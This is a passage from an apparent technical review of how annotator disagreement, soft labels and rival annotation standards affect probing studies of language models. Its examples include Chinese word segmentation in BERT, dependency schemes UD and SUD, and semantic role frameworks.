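A share of 0.5 could mean that every reader hesitated, or that half were sure of one answer and half of the other. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five annotators label 225 items for natural language inference and rate their own confidence from 1 to 6. Mean confidence was 5.39 on items where all five agreed and 4.67 where they split 3–2, so annotators were somewhat less sure on the split items but still fairly confident. A readout near 0.5 on such items may match the group's division without matching any individual annotator's judgment.

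Researchers who want to measure each annotator's uncertainty have to ask annotators about it. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) collected a soft label from each person for images of everyday objects. But people are poor at giving numerical probabilities, so Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had annotators answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits an image might show. A segmentation study could also offer "unsure" at every interval.

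A model's uncertainty is also distinct from disagreement among people. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) tested 29 models on data that included inference items many people had labelled. They averaged the entropy of the models' predictions for each item and compared it with the entropy of the human labels. On one set of items, the rank correlation was 0.39 for a group of smaller models and 0.28 for a group with about a billion parameters. On another set, the correlations were −0.01 and 0.13, respectively.

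Those were the models' own predictions, whereas a probe's probabilities depend on how the researcher trained the probe. Singh and colleagues' experiment shows this. They trained a small classifier, essentially a probe, on fixed vectors from pretrained models, using majority labels in one condition and soft labels in the other. The vectors were identical, but the classifier's probabilities were clearly closer to the human shares when it was trained on soft labels. A 0.95 from a probe trained on majority labels therefore isn't evidence that the model itself is 95 per cent sure of anything.

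### What soft-label training changes

Singh and colleagues report these averages over ten random seeds:

| Dataset | Annotators per item | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels (%) | Accuracy, soft labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (inference) | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8 | 55.3 |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
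| CIFAR-10H-Hard (images) | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

Singh and colleagues report an average fall in divergence of 32 per cent, but their figures of 13, 16 and 32 per cent average about 20. The improvement is still significant on all three datasets, and accuracy either rose or stayed about the same.

Some of the benefit that earlier studies attributed to soft labels may have come from correcting bad ones. Collecting several labels for an image often changes the majority answer, so a model trained on the new soft labels also learns from better majority labels. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects by also training models on the new majority labels alone. They re-annotated part of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with about six people per image, and the majority label changed for around 3 per cent of images. On images where annotators had differed, the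 three networks scored as follows against the original labels:

| Network | New majority labels (%) | Soft labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 58.0 | 58.9 |
| Two hidden layers | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| LeNet (convolutional) | 69.8 | 73.7 |

The soft labels used here give less weight to "unsure" answers. They added one to four points to the gain from relabelling, although results varied by a point or two between random seeds. Pavlovic and colleagues think the larger benefits are steadier training and probabilities closer to the split in human answers on difficult images.

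Their second dataset shows the risk of taking soft labels from a model. It consists of ambiguous digits that software generated by blending two numerals, and the original labels were another model's probabilities. When people labelled the same images, the majority answer changed for about a third of them.

Label smoothing moves a fixed amount of probability from the gold label to the others. It is a useful comparison because it discourages overconfidence without using any information about which items people dispute. In *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026), models trained with smoothing identified the regional style of a script about as accurately as models trained on soft labels (65.7 and 65.1 per cent). But their Jensen–Shannon score against an expert's judgement was worse (0.216 compared with 0.193), and the gap was wider on transitional examples (0.264 compared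 with 0.196). The model evidently learned something from soft labels about which examples are borderline. The soft variants also scored better than training on single labels (0.290), though in repeated runs of one variant the difference was significant in only one of two tests.

Elaborate training methods don't seem to be needed. Kurniawan and colleagues tried 14 methods on six datasets, and the best were usually two of the simplest: training on soft labels, and treating each annotator's label as a separate example. If every item has n annotators, these two methods are equivalent, because the cross-entropies for the individual labels add up to n times the cross-entropy for the soft label.

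A probe trained on soft labels still needs the control task for memorisation, but the task should assign each distinct character a fixed random share instead of a fixed random label.

### Matching people and making good decisions

Software that has to divide a sentence can't place 0.55 of a boundary. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, object that soft scores measure calibration, by which they mean how closely a model's probabilities match the human shares, and not the quality of its decisions. Their alternative keeps yes-or-no decisions but makes a mistake cheaper when annotators were divided. The cost of a wrong decision is the absolute value of

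Δ = log((votes for + 1) / (votes against + 1))

and normalised excess cost is the total cost of a model's mistakes divided by the cost of getting everything wrong. On a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity, a simple classifier had an error rate of 5.3 per cent but an excess cost of only 1.8 per cent, so its mistakes were mostly on comments that had divided the annotators.

If 20 readers had produced the shares in our example, A's single mistake would go against a vote of 11 to 9. A's error rate is 20 per cent, but it disagrees with individual readers' judgments just 2 percentage points more often than the majority labels do. For B, that excess is zero. B is therefore still slightly better for someone who needs a single division of the text and accepts the majority's, regardless of the soft scores.

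The objection is sound for choosing a segmenter, but a researcher validating a readout often wants to know whether the activations carry information about where readers disagree. B puts the five intervals in exactly the same order as the readers do, from 1.0 down to 0.0, but it pushes the values towards the extremes. Dividing its log-odds by 2.5 cuts its squared distance from 0.049 to 0.021 without changing any of its decisions. Before concluding that a model doesn't represent the readers' disagreement, a researcher should fit this kind of adjustment on separate sentences and score the readout again. Five intervals are far too few to tell whether B's order is more than luck, since its top three values differ by only 0.04.

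Excess cost also relies on the assumption that either answer is acceptable when the vote is close. Kang and Mussmann say this about comments that split annotators 6–4. The assumption is reasonable when people are unsure, but less so when they firmly disagree. If four in ten raters are certain that a chatbot's reply is harmful, overruling them isn't a small mistake just because the vote was close.

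### Conventions and reasons that averages hide

Suppose half the annotators follow Peking University's segmentation standard and half follow Microsoft's. In the Li Le sentence, the two standards differ only inside the name and before "company", so the share of annotators marking a boundary is 0.5 at each of those intervals. A readout of 0.5 at both matches the shares, though it follows neither standard. A readout that followed Peking University's rules exactly would be off by 0.5 at each and look much worse.

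The separate shares don't show how judgments at the two intervals are related. Everyone who splits the name also splits off "company", so only two divisions occur, but both shares would also be 0.5 if all four combinations were equally common.

One remedy is to predict each annotator's labels. The competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe has a separate task in which a system is given an annotator's identity and has to predict that person's answer. A system that had learned which annotators follow which standard would make no errors on the Li Le sentence, while one that had only the shares would be wrong half the time at the disputed intervals. At least two of the teams got shares by counting individual predictions, but individual labels can't be recovered from shares.

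Annotators' reasons raise the same difficulty. In hate-speech datasets, people often highlight the words that led them to a label, and researchers usually keep only the words a majority chose. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, tried keeping the differences, by giving each word a weight that reflects how many annotators highlighted it. They then trained BERT models to predict the labels while directing their attention to the highlighted words. The table compares one method trained on majority labels and highlights with the same method trained on soft ones:

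| Measure | English, majority | English, soft | Portuguese, majority | Portuguese, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.696 | 0.684 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| Soft accuracy | 0.644 | 0.694 | 0.877 | 0.876 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.061 | 0.048 |
| Ranking highlighted words above others | 0.753 | 0.798 | 0.831 | 0.814 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer labels and highlights generally do better. In English, they did better on every measure here except plain accuracy. In Portuguese, the evidence is mixed. One further measure, the overlap between the model's highlighted words and the human ones, fell from 0.716 to 0.429 with the soft version. The Portuguese annotators were two experts who agreed more, so there was less disagreement to learn from. Each result comes from a single random seed. Training also pushed the model's attention towards human highlights,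 so a match is weak evidence of what the model would have relied on otherwise.

An example from Muscato and colleagues shows how averaging can merge annotators' reasons. Two annotators called a post about immigration hate speech and a third called it merely offensive. They highlighted six, five and eight words as their reasons. The model trained on soft labels highlighted nine, covering every word that any annotator had chosen. The result is closer to a pooled list that no annotator gave than to the diversity of human reasons that Muscato and colleagues say it captured. The model also reversed the shares, giving 0.7 to "offensive" and 0.3 to "hate speech".

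Annotators' reasons can differ even when their labels match. Riedler and colleagues had the same people judge each statement twice, first against a caption and then against the photograph it described. The researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 234 pairs the annotator kept both the label and the reason, but in 157 the label stayed the same and the reason changed. A score based on labels would miss those 157 changes. In segmentation, two readers might both keep 江水 "river water" whole, one because it is short and the other because it is familiar. Their labels would match on that word but differ on a short compound that neither had seen before.

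## Probing Chinese models under several standards

In 2020, Wang and colleagues probed Chinese BERT for word structure, and to their knowledge were the first to do so. They trained a separate linear probe for each of 12 layers on each of five corpora. They left out the component that segmenters often use to make neighbouring labels fit together, so that the scores would depend as much as possible on the activations. The last column below gives the scores of full neural segmenters for comparison.

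| Corpus | Training sentences | Characters per word (test set) | F1, layer 1 | F1, best layer | F1, full segmenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Chinese Treebank 9.0 | 93,500 | 1.57 | 80.7 | 92.2 (layer 4) | 96.5 |
| Academia Sinica | 638,000 | 1.61 | 78.8 | 92.0 (layer 7) | 96.2 |
| City University | 47,700 | 1.65 | 75.4 | 91.3 (layer 4) | 97.2 |
| Microsoft Research | 78,200 | 1.74 | 79.0 | 89.7 (layer 7) | 97.4 |
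| Peking University | 17,100 | 1.65 | 75.7 | 88.7 (layer 4) | 96.1 |

Scores rise steeply up to layer 3 or 4, stay close to their peak until layer 8, and fall to between 85.8 and 89.7 at layer 12. Wang and colleagues conclude that BERT captures word information strongly in its middle layers.

### Controls

The probes were not compared with either standard control, which would be probes trained on random labels for each character and probes trained on a BERT with untrained weights. Layer 1 is a partial substitute, and the best layers beat it by 11 to 16 points with the same probe and labels. A probe that had only memorised each character's usual label could do so about as well at layer 1, where the character's identity is easy to recover, so the gain probably comes from context. But a probe can use context without detecting words. By layer 4, the vector for 波 in 宁波港 "Ningbo Port" may carry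 the identities of its neighbours, and a probe trained on millions of labelled characters can memorise common pairs. An untrained network also mixes neighbours into each vector, so testing one would show how accurate a probe can be by memorising pairs.

Goriely and Buttery (2025), in *BabyLM's First Words*, ran that control on other models and found that the baseline varied by language. They trained small language models on phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, using transcripts of what was said around children in 31 languages, with the word boundaries removed. They then used a linear probe to distinguish the last phoneme of each word from the others. The two kinds were equally common, so guessing should give 50 per cent, but on untrained networks the probe scored from 51 per cent for French to 68 per cent for Italian. Four vowels end 84 per cent of Italian words, so recognising the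 phoneme is enough to beat chance. Every trained model still did better than its untrained counterpart. The baseline could also vary between segmentation standards, so each standard needs its own untrained baseline.

Wang and colleagues did report a baseline for attention heads. They measured how much attention weight the first character of a word puts on the last, and the reverse, in the treebank and the Peking University corpus. In the treebank, one head in layer 3 put 64.7 per cent of the first character's weight on the last, and another put 59.7 per cent of the last character's weight on the first. The baseline, attention spread evenly over the sentence, would give 3.8 per cent.

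Uniform attention is a weak baseline. Many Chinese words have two characters, so a head that always attended to the previous character would link the end of each such word to its beginning. One head in layer 7 puts 92 per cent of its weight on the previous character, but no head in that layer exceeds 38.2 per cent on the link from last character to first. The 59.7 per cent therefore suggests some sensitivity to words, though the margin is about 20 points rather than 56.

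The same head had the strongest link from first character to last in both corpora, but this doesn't favour either standard, because the two agree at most intervals. The link was weaker in the Peking University corpus (58.4 per cent), but its sentences are longer, which spreads attention more thinly. The heads also make some links that are wrong under any standard. In the Ningbo sentence, the strongest head links 利, the first character of 利用 "use", to 外, the first character of 外资 "foreign investment". The researchers didn't use the heads' weights to divide the text into words, so there is no F1 score to compare with the probes' scores.

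### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers also fine-tuned BERT, which means training the whole model further on a particular task, and then trained the segmentation probes again. They tried eight tasks. These are the changes in best F1 for the four with the largest effects:

| Task | Treebank | Academia Sinica | City University | Microsoft | Peking University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | +2.4 | +1.8 | +2.2 | +0.9 | +2.4 |
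| Chunking (grouping words into short phrases) | +2.2 | +1.7 | +1.9 | +0.8 | +2.3 |
| Named entity recognition | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Natural language inference | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Wang and colleagues read this as evidence that tagging and chunking rely most on word information and that inference relies on it least. The result for tagging and chunking has a simpler explanation. Their data came from earlier releases of the Penn Chinese Treebank, and a model that tags characters has to learn where the treebank's words begin and end, so fine-tuning taught BERT some segmentation directly. The gain carried over in full to Peking University's standard but by less than half to Microsoft's, which joins long names that the treebank divides. This is the closest the study comes to comparing standards.

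The fall after training on inference shows that boundaries became harder to read with a linear probe, but the model may still use words for inference. Oddly, the Peking University score hardly moved. The other four tasks changed the average by 0.25 points or less, changes too small to tell from noise without repeated runs.

### Why five good scores do not identify a standard

Each probe learned its standard from labels that follow that standard. Suppose the activations contain two quantities for each interval: u, which is high wherever two meaningful pieces meet, and v, which is high inside names. A probe trained on Peking University's labels can learn to place a boundary when u > 0.5, and one trained on Microsoft's can learn to do so when u − v > 0.5. Between 李 and 乐 in Li Le's name, u might be 0.9 and v 0.8. The first probe would then divide the name and the second would keep it whole,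 and each would be right under its own standard. Neither rule is in the model itself, because the probes learned from the labels how to use u and v.

A probe's weights thus determine which standard it follows, as the markers do in He and colleagues' segmenter. Those markers also worked with eight corpora. Subject to the caveats about controls, similar scores on five standards therefore show that the activations contain enough information to support each standard, but leave open whether the model has its own way of dividing text.

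The differences between the scores are no more informative. The corpora differ in much more than their rules, so we can't conclude from scores of 92.2 on the treebank and 88.7 on the Peking University corpus that BERT's words are more like the treebank's.

One difference is word length. A word in the middle of a sentence counts as correct only if the probe gets both edges and every interval inside it right, so a word of n characters needs n + 1 correct decisions. If the probe has a 97 per cent chance of being right at each interval, independently of the others, it recovers 94 per cent of one-character words but only 78 per cent of seven-character words such as 中华人民共和国 "People's Republic of China". The same accuracy per interval therefore gives a lower F1 under a standard with longer words. In the table of probe scores, F1 falls as words get longer in every corpus except Peking University's.

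That exception has the fewest training sentences. All the probes were trained for three passes over their data at a low learning rate. If each update used the same number of sentences, the Peking University probe had about one thirty-seventh as many updates as the Academia Sinica probe and may have been undertrained. Size can't explain the whole order, because City University's corpus is smaller than Microsoft's but scored higher.

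A change of text can also lower segmentation accuracy. In *Segment First or Comprehend First?*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) built a segmenter whose dictionary came from a language model's division of raw text. They used no human segmentation labels, so building the dictionary from one corpus and testing it on another changed only the source text. F1 was still 8.5 to 18 points lower than with a dictionary built from the test corpus. A dictionary depends on vocabulary more than a probe does, so a probe would probably lose less. But the change of text must also explain some of the accuracy that Fu and colleagues' segmenters lost on corpora other than their own.

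Academia Sinica and City University use traditional characters. Converting their text to simplified characters raised the scores of Qwen1.5-7B, a Chinese chat model, from 67.9 to 78.4 and from 69.1 to 82.5, even though the standards stayed the same. Much of the gain probably came from removing a problem that a probe wouldn't have. The model sometimes rewrote traditional characters as simplified ones in its answers, which then didn't match the reference.

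For these scores, Zhang and colleagues had simply asked chat models to put spaces between words. The results make it hard to treat F1 as a measure of preference:

| Model and method | Academia Sinica | City University | Microsoft | Peking University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained probes | 92.0 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 88.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, prompted | 78.4 | 82.5 | 84.2 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 76.5 | 80.6 | 75.0 | 76.3 |

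Qwen's order is the reverse of BERT's, and GPT-4's matches neither. These differences may come from the models themselves, but the methods used to test them also differed. A prompted answer also shows how a model divides text when asked for words, which may partly reflect segmented corpora or segmentation software output in its training data. Zhang and colleagues add that some of the models' divisions may reflect a sound understanding of the language even though they don't match the gold standard.

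### A design that could tell standards apart

A better study would keep the text the same and change only the labels. Annotators would segment one set of sentences under every standard, just as the same text has been annotated under rival schemes for semantic roles. Researchers would then train a probe on each version, using the same number of examples.

Gong and colleagues came close to producing such a text. Their 1,500 hand-corrected sentences contain the words of the treebank's, Peking University's and Microsoft's standards. Ten postgraduate students made the corrections in about eight hours each, so the work isn't prohibitively long. But the researchers didn't note which standard each word came from. Each sentence came from one of the three corpora, where its original division survives, but someone would have to reconstruct its divisions under the other two standards.

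Automatic conversion makes the standards look too similar. *A Probabilistic Toolkit for Multi-grained Word Segmentation in Chinese* describes earlier work that relied on it for training data. In Gong's sentences, 25.5 per cent of words belonged to a nested structure before the students' corrections and 28.4 per cent afterwards, so conversion had missed cases that a cross-standard study needs.

Chen and colleagues' four versions of the GSD treebank share one text, but software produced three of the divisions. When the researchers trained a segmenter on each version, its F1 was 94.0 on GSD's division and 86.9 on the Peking University version. Some standards may be harder to learn even from identical text, although mistakes by the software that divided the text could also explain the gap. Either way, scores on matched text still need a baseline for each standard.

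Once the text is ready, the researcher can make a table of scores, with training standards as rows and test standards as columns. Let F(s, t) be the score of a probe trained on standard s and tested against standard t, and let G(s, t) be the score of s's own gold division against t. If the probe has learned only s, F(s, t) should be close to or a little below G(s, t). If F(s, t) is clearly higher, then where the probe departs from s, it tends to follow t. A probe that just misses some boundaries will also tend to follow any coarser standard, so the researcher needs the same table for an untrained network as a comparison.

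The most informative step is to separate disputed intervals from undisputed ones. In the Li Le sentence, the five intervals where Peking University and Microsoft agree can't tell us which standard a readout follows. At the other two, a readout that is right under one standard is wrong under the other. Accuracy on the disputed intervals therefore adds up to 100 per cent across the two standards. Imagine 1,000 intervals, of which 100 are disputed between standards A and B:

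| Readout | Undisputed intervals (%) | Disputed, scored by A (%) | Disputed, scored by B (%) | All, scored by A (%) | All, scored by B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on A | 97 | 95 | 5 | 96.8 | 87.8 |
| Probe trained on B | 97 | 5 | 95 | 87.8 | 96.8 |
| No segmentation labels, no leaning | 97 | 50 | 50 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| No segmentation labels, leaning to A | 97 | 80 | 20 | 95.3 | 89.3 |

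Wang and colleagues' method yields only the two scores of 96.8, which look like equal support for both standards. A model's own tendency would show in the last two rows, which require a readout that hasn't learned either standard's conventions.

One way to get such a readout is to train a probe only on undisputed intervals, where the labels don't favor any standard, and test it on the disputed ones. The probe could still rely on a shortcut, such as the identity of the characters or the overall frequency of boundaries in training, so it too needs the untrained network as a control.

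No published study appears to have combined all these parts for Chinese, in BERT or a newer model. The parts exist separately, including several readouts that don't use segmentation labels.

### Readouts without segmentation labels

BERT learned by predicting characters that its trainers had hidden, or masked. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Word Segmentation with BERT Oriented Probing and Transformation*, used this to measure how closely two neighbouring characters belong together. They masked character i and recorded its vector Hᵢ. Then they masked its neighbour j as well and recorded the new vector at i, Hᵢ,ⱼ. They did the same from j's side and averaged the two changes:

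d = (|Hᵢ,ⱼ − Hᵢ| + |Hⱼ,ᵢ − Hⱼ|) / 2

If hiding j greatly changes BERT's representation at i, the two characters probably form a word. Placing a boundary wherever d was below 10 gave an F1 of 74.8 on the Peking University corpus and 72.5 on Microsoft's. These scores are well below those of the trained probes, as expected for a method that has no labels from which to learn the conventions. They are also below the 80.0 and 81.3 achieved by nVBE, a 2012 method based on how predictable characters are from their neighbours in raw text. So they don't show that BERT captures more about words than simple statistics do.

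Li and colleagues raised F1 to 84.1 and 83.0 by fine-tuning BERT repeatedly on its own most confident decisions. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023) avoided the slow repeated masking by combining a BERT classifier with the signal from a separate segmentation model. Both methods are sensible ways to build a segmenter, but they change the model or add to it, so 74.8 and 72.5 are the relevant figures for interpretability.

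An example from the 2022 paper shows why disputed intervals should be scored separately. The gold segmentation of a phrase meaning "submit to the city government" is 送交 / 市政府. The BERT method produced 送交 / 市 / 政府, while an earlier neural segmenter produced 送 / 交市 / 政府. Neither gets credit for "city government". But the BERT method only split it into "city" and "government", which Li and colleagues regard as a matter of how finely to segment. The earlier segmenter joined the end of "submit" to "city", which created a crossing segment.

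Because the distance d is also graded, it allows a more interesting test than F1. A researcher could compare its values at intervals where every standard has a boundary, where none does, and where the standards disagree. If the values at the disputed intervals fall between the other two sets, the model may represent degrees of cohesion, with each standard corresponding to a different cutoff. If they split into two groups, the model may be treating some kinds of compound as words and others as phrases. Moving the threshold would help only in the first case.

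The choice of model matters because training can build in particular segmentation conventions. *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT (2019)* describes a version of BERT trained by masking whole words, using LTP, a standard segmentation tool, to identify them. Even a readout that uses no labels could therefore recover LTP's conventions from that model.

Goriely and Buttery tested word-boundary cues that come from the model's predictions. Some measured how uncertain or wrong the model was about the next phoneme, since phonemes inside a word are usually easier to predict than the start of a new one. The most successful cue was the probability that the utterance would end at that point. In a Chinese model, the probability of a comma or full stop could serve the same purpose. However, cues from untrained models reached a boundary F1 of only 20 in Quechua but 55 in Cantonese, mainly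 because Cantonese words are short (2.4 phonemes on average, compared with 6.2 in Quechua), so even random boundaries are often correct. For the same reason, a segmentation standard that divides text into shorter words will raise the score of a poor readout.

Goriely and Buttery also question their own gold labels. They took word boundaries from ordinary spelling, but young children may treat a common phrase as one unit, and a method that appears to fail may be finding morphemes instead of words. The difficulty of deciding where words begin and end is obvious in Chinese, but it also affects languages that put spaces between words.

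### Word recovery in current language models

Many more recent language models read multi-character tokens, so their input already groups some characters. Finding those groups in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the models formed them. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, avoided this problem by feeding English questions to three models one character at a time. They then checked whether the models rebuilt the tokens they would normally have received.

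The researchers compared the activation vector at each character with the model's stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and kept the five best matches. They counted a token as recovered if it was among the five at any character in the text. At the best layer, they could recover between 51 and 97 per cent of the normal tokens, depending on the model and the questions. Subtracting the directions for those tokens from the early layers onwards sharply reduced the models' accuracy, but subtracting them only in late layers made little difference. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in early layers reduced both recovery and accuracy. These interventions give stronger evidence than a probe alone because they test what the models use.

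The recovery score is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B recovered only 51 to 55 per cent of tokens, yet its accuracy fell by just 2 to 9 points on single-character input. Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56 to 71 per cent, but its accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points. Within a family of models, early recovery was associated with robustness, but Yang and colleagues could not explain the differences between families.

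*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) measured how much the activations of Qwen3-4B change from one token to the next in natural stories. The change peaked just after sentence boundaries. The measure needs no labels to compute and could be applied between Chinese characters, but punctuation usually marks sentence boundaries, and they are much larger breaks than the one between 奔驰 "Benz" and 公司 "company".

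Adapting word recovery to Chinese would require one more baseline, the tokenizer's own division of the text. The "words" in Yang and colleagues' study are units in each model's vocabulary, which typically depend on how often strings occur in text. If a vocabulary contains 市政府 "city government" as a single token, a model that rebuilds it from three characters may agree with Peking University's standard only because the vocabulary does. The researcher should therefore first score the tokenizer's division against every standard, then examine the intervals where the model's activations differ from that division.

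## Probing under rival schemes for syntax and semantic roles

For syntax, researchers already have what a fair comparison of Chinese segmentation standards would need, which is the same sentences annotated under rival schemes. A dependency tree links every word to another word, its head, except for one root word that has no head. Linguists agree that "from" and "room" belong together in "from the room", but not about which of them is the head. Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme with treebanks in many languages, favours content words such as "room". A variant called Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) favours function words. According to *The Grammar Does the Work* (2026), auxiliaries in SUD govern their verbs, prepositions govern their nouns, and complementisers such as "that" govern their clauses. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", the main differences concern four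 words:

| Word | Head under UD | Head under SUD |
|---|---|---|
| has | chased | none (root) |
| chased | none (root) | has |
| from | room | chased |
| room | chased | from |

UD's rule makes trees more alike across languages. English expresses "from the room" with a preposition and Finnish with a case ending, but UD can link the verb directly to "room" in both. SUD makes such differences in surface form visible. Both conventions are reasonable, and software can convert a treebank from one to the other.

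### The structural probe in 13 languages

The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, looks for a whole tree in a model's activations. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The probe learns a matrix B that makes distances between activation vectors match distances in the tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ tree distance between words i and j

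A second matrix does the same for depth, the number of links between a word and the root. "Chased" and "room" are one link apart under UD and two under SUD, so probes for the two schemes must fit different targets from the same activations.

In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) combined the two parts to recover trees with heads. In any pair of words, only the one nearer the root could be the head of the other, and an algorithm picked the tree with the smallest total distance. They measured accuracy by the unlabelled attachment score, the share of words with the right head. They tested a multilingual BERT and separate ELMo models on treebanks in 13 languages, each in a UD and an SUD version.

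On average, BERT's activations fitted UD better, by 3 points at layer 7 and by 4 points when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. ELMo's activations also fitted UD significantly better. In BERT's best layers, UD's advantage was 10 points or more for Italian and Japanese, but Russian scored 71 under UD and 69 under SUD, and Chinese 51 and 46. Basque fitted SUD better. The paper reports no clear difference for Finnish, Korean and Turkish, but it also gives Turkish scores of 52 under UD and 43 under SUD, a large advantage for UD, so one of the two statements is probably a mistake. The gap between the schemes stayed almost the same when the researchers cut every treebank to the size of the smallest, 3,664 sentences.

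### A preference of the model or an easier tree

Kulmizev and colleagues describe these results as a preference for UD, but SUD trees also tend to be taller. In the example sentence, the longest path down from the root has two links under UD (chased → room → from) and four under SUD (has → chased → from → room → the). Across the 13 treebanks, this height averages 4.20 under UD and 5.91 under SUD. UD's advantage was larger in languages where SUD added more height, with a correlation of 0.82.

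The correlation fits the explanation that the probe does worse on tall trees, but it would also appear if BERT linked content words directly. SUD trees are tallest in languages with many function words, which is also where the two schemes differ most. Japanese, with many postpositions and auxiliaries, has an average tree height of 4.40 under UD and 8.18 under SUD. In the Korean treebank the heights are 3.86 and 4.07, because its annotators treated many function words as part of the neighbouring content word. This choice of word boundaries left little difference between the schemes for a comparison to detect.

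To check whether SUD is simply harder to learn, Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers that could adjust BERT itself. The parsers attached 89.9 per cent of words correctly under UD and 89.6 per cent under SUD, not a significant difference. Tuora, Przepiórkowski and Leczkowski (2021), in *Comparing Learnability of Two Dependency Schemes*, found that SUD was often slightly easier to learn. They compared five parsing systems on 21 treebanks, and 46 of the 58 significant differences favoured SUD. The advantage came mostly from parsers that score whole trees. Results for parsers that build a tree step by step were almost evenly split between the two schemes.

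These results make it unlikely that UD is easier for every method. But a parser with many adjustable layers can learn trees that a structural probe cannot fit, because the probe is restricted to one linear transformation for distance and another for depth. UD's advantage could therefore still come from the probe. Training both probes on an untrained network would show how much of the gap appears without any learned syntax.

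Later work on the probe itself gives the tree-height explanation some support. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on UD trees using activations from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probes missed more links when the two words were far apart in the sentence and when the head was deep in the tree. The predictability of the words made little difference. At a depth of ten, the trained probes did no better than distances between the raw activations.

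SUD places many of the same words deeper, so a probe with this weakness would score lower under SUD whatever the model represents. Links between distant words should lower scores under UD instead, but UD's links are only slightly longer on average (3.14 words, compared with 3.00). Diego-Simón and colleagues didn't test SUD, and they leave open whether the weakness lies in the probe or the model. The weakness may arise because the probe learned mostly from links between adjacent words, because the model encodes trees in a way that a linear probe distorts, or because the model represents deep structure poorly.

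Some of the probe's mistakes don't depend on the scheme. In sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tends to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". Neither UD nor SUD allows the link to "cabinet", so it is an error whichever convention is used, like a crossing segment in Chinese.

Jian and Reddy (2022), in *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, got the opposite result from Kulmizev and colleagues, using a method that isn't trained on trees. Jian and Reddy had BERT replace a word with others of the same kind, such as "kids" with "girls" in "the kids run in a park", which should leave the syntax unchanged. They averaged the word's attention weights over the altered sentences, repeated this for the other words, and built the tree with the highest total attention. If the direction of links is ignored, the trees contained 59.0 per cent of SUD's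 links in an English corpus and 46.4 per cent of UD's.

That isn't decisive evidence for SUD either. If attention favours nearby words, this readout will do better under SUD because SUD's links are shorter. The studies also used different versions of BERT. But SUD's lead here is 12.6 points, compared with UD's 4-point lead in the multilingual average, so anyone claiming that "BERT prefers UD" needs to say which readout they mean.

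### One text under three schemes for semantic roles

Semantic roles describe who did what to whom. In "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary was given a book by John", John has the same role, although he is the subject of only the first sentence. Linguists disagree about how many roles there are and whether different verbs share them. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) compared three schemes. PropBank numbers each verb's roles, VerbNet uses about 30 roles that many verbs share, and FrameNet defines separate roles for each type of situation, such as buying.

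| Scheme | Role of "Mary" in "Mary bought a book" | English labels | German labels | English accuracy (%) | German accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | Arg0 | 5 | 10 | 96 | 71 |
| VerbNet | Agent | 23 | 29 | 94 | 73 |
| FrameNet | Buyer | 189 | 300 | 92 | 59 |

Within each language, the sentences were the same under all three schemes. A linear probe received vectors for the verb and for one of its arguments (a participant such as "Mary") and predicted the role. Each vector was a weighted sum of multilingual BERT's layers:

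h = γ(w₀h₀ + w₁h₁ + … + w₁₂h₁₂)

The weights w add up to one, and γ sets the overall scale. The probe learned w and γ along with its classifier, using separate weights for the verb and the argument. A large weight on a layer therefore suggests that the layer contains information useful to the probe. Kuznetsov and Gurevych measured the KL divergence between these weights and those of probes for simpler tasks, such as identifying the word or its grammatical relation.

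For arguments, the probes for all three schemes used the same layers as those for grammatical relations. For verbs, the English PropBank probe used those layers again, while the English VerbNet and FrameNet probes gave more weight to lower layers, where probes find word identity. Kuznetsov and Gurevych connect this difference to the schemes' design, since VerbNet and FrameNet assign roles according to groups of verbs with related meanings. A researcher who had tried only PropBank would therefore have concluded that role information about verbs follows syntax, whereas trying only FrameNet would have led them to emphasise word meaning.

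The schemes label the same text, which removes a confound that weakened the comparison of five Chinese corpora. Topic, vocabulary, sentence length and the total number of examples therefore can't explain the differences between schemes. But the schemes still differ in their number of labels, so the roughly 23,900 arguments in the English data give an average of about 4,800 per PropBank label and 130 per FrameNet label. The lower accuracy for FrameNet may reflect this harder classification task more than a worse match to BERT.

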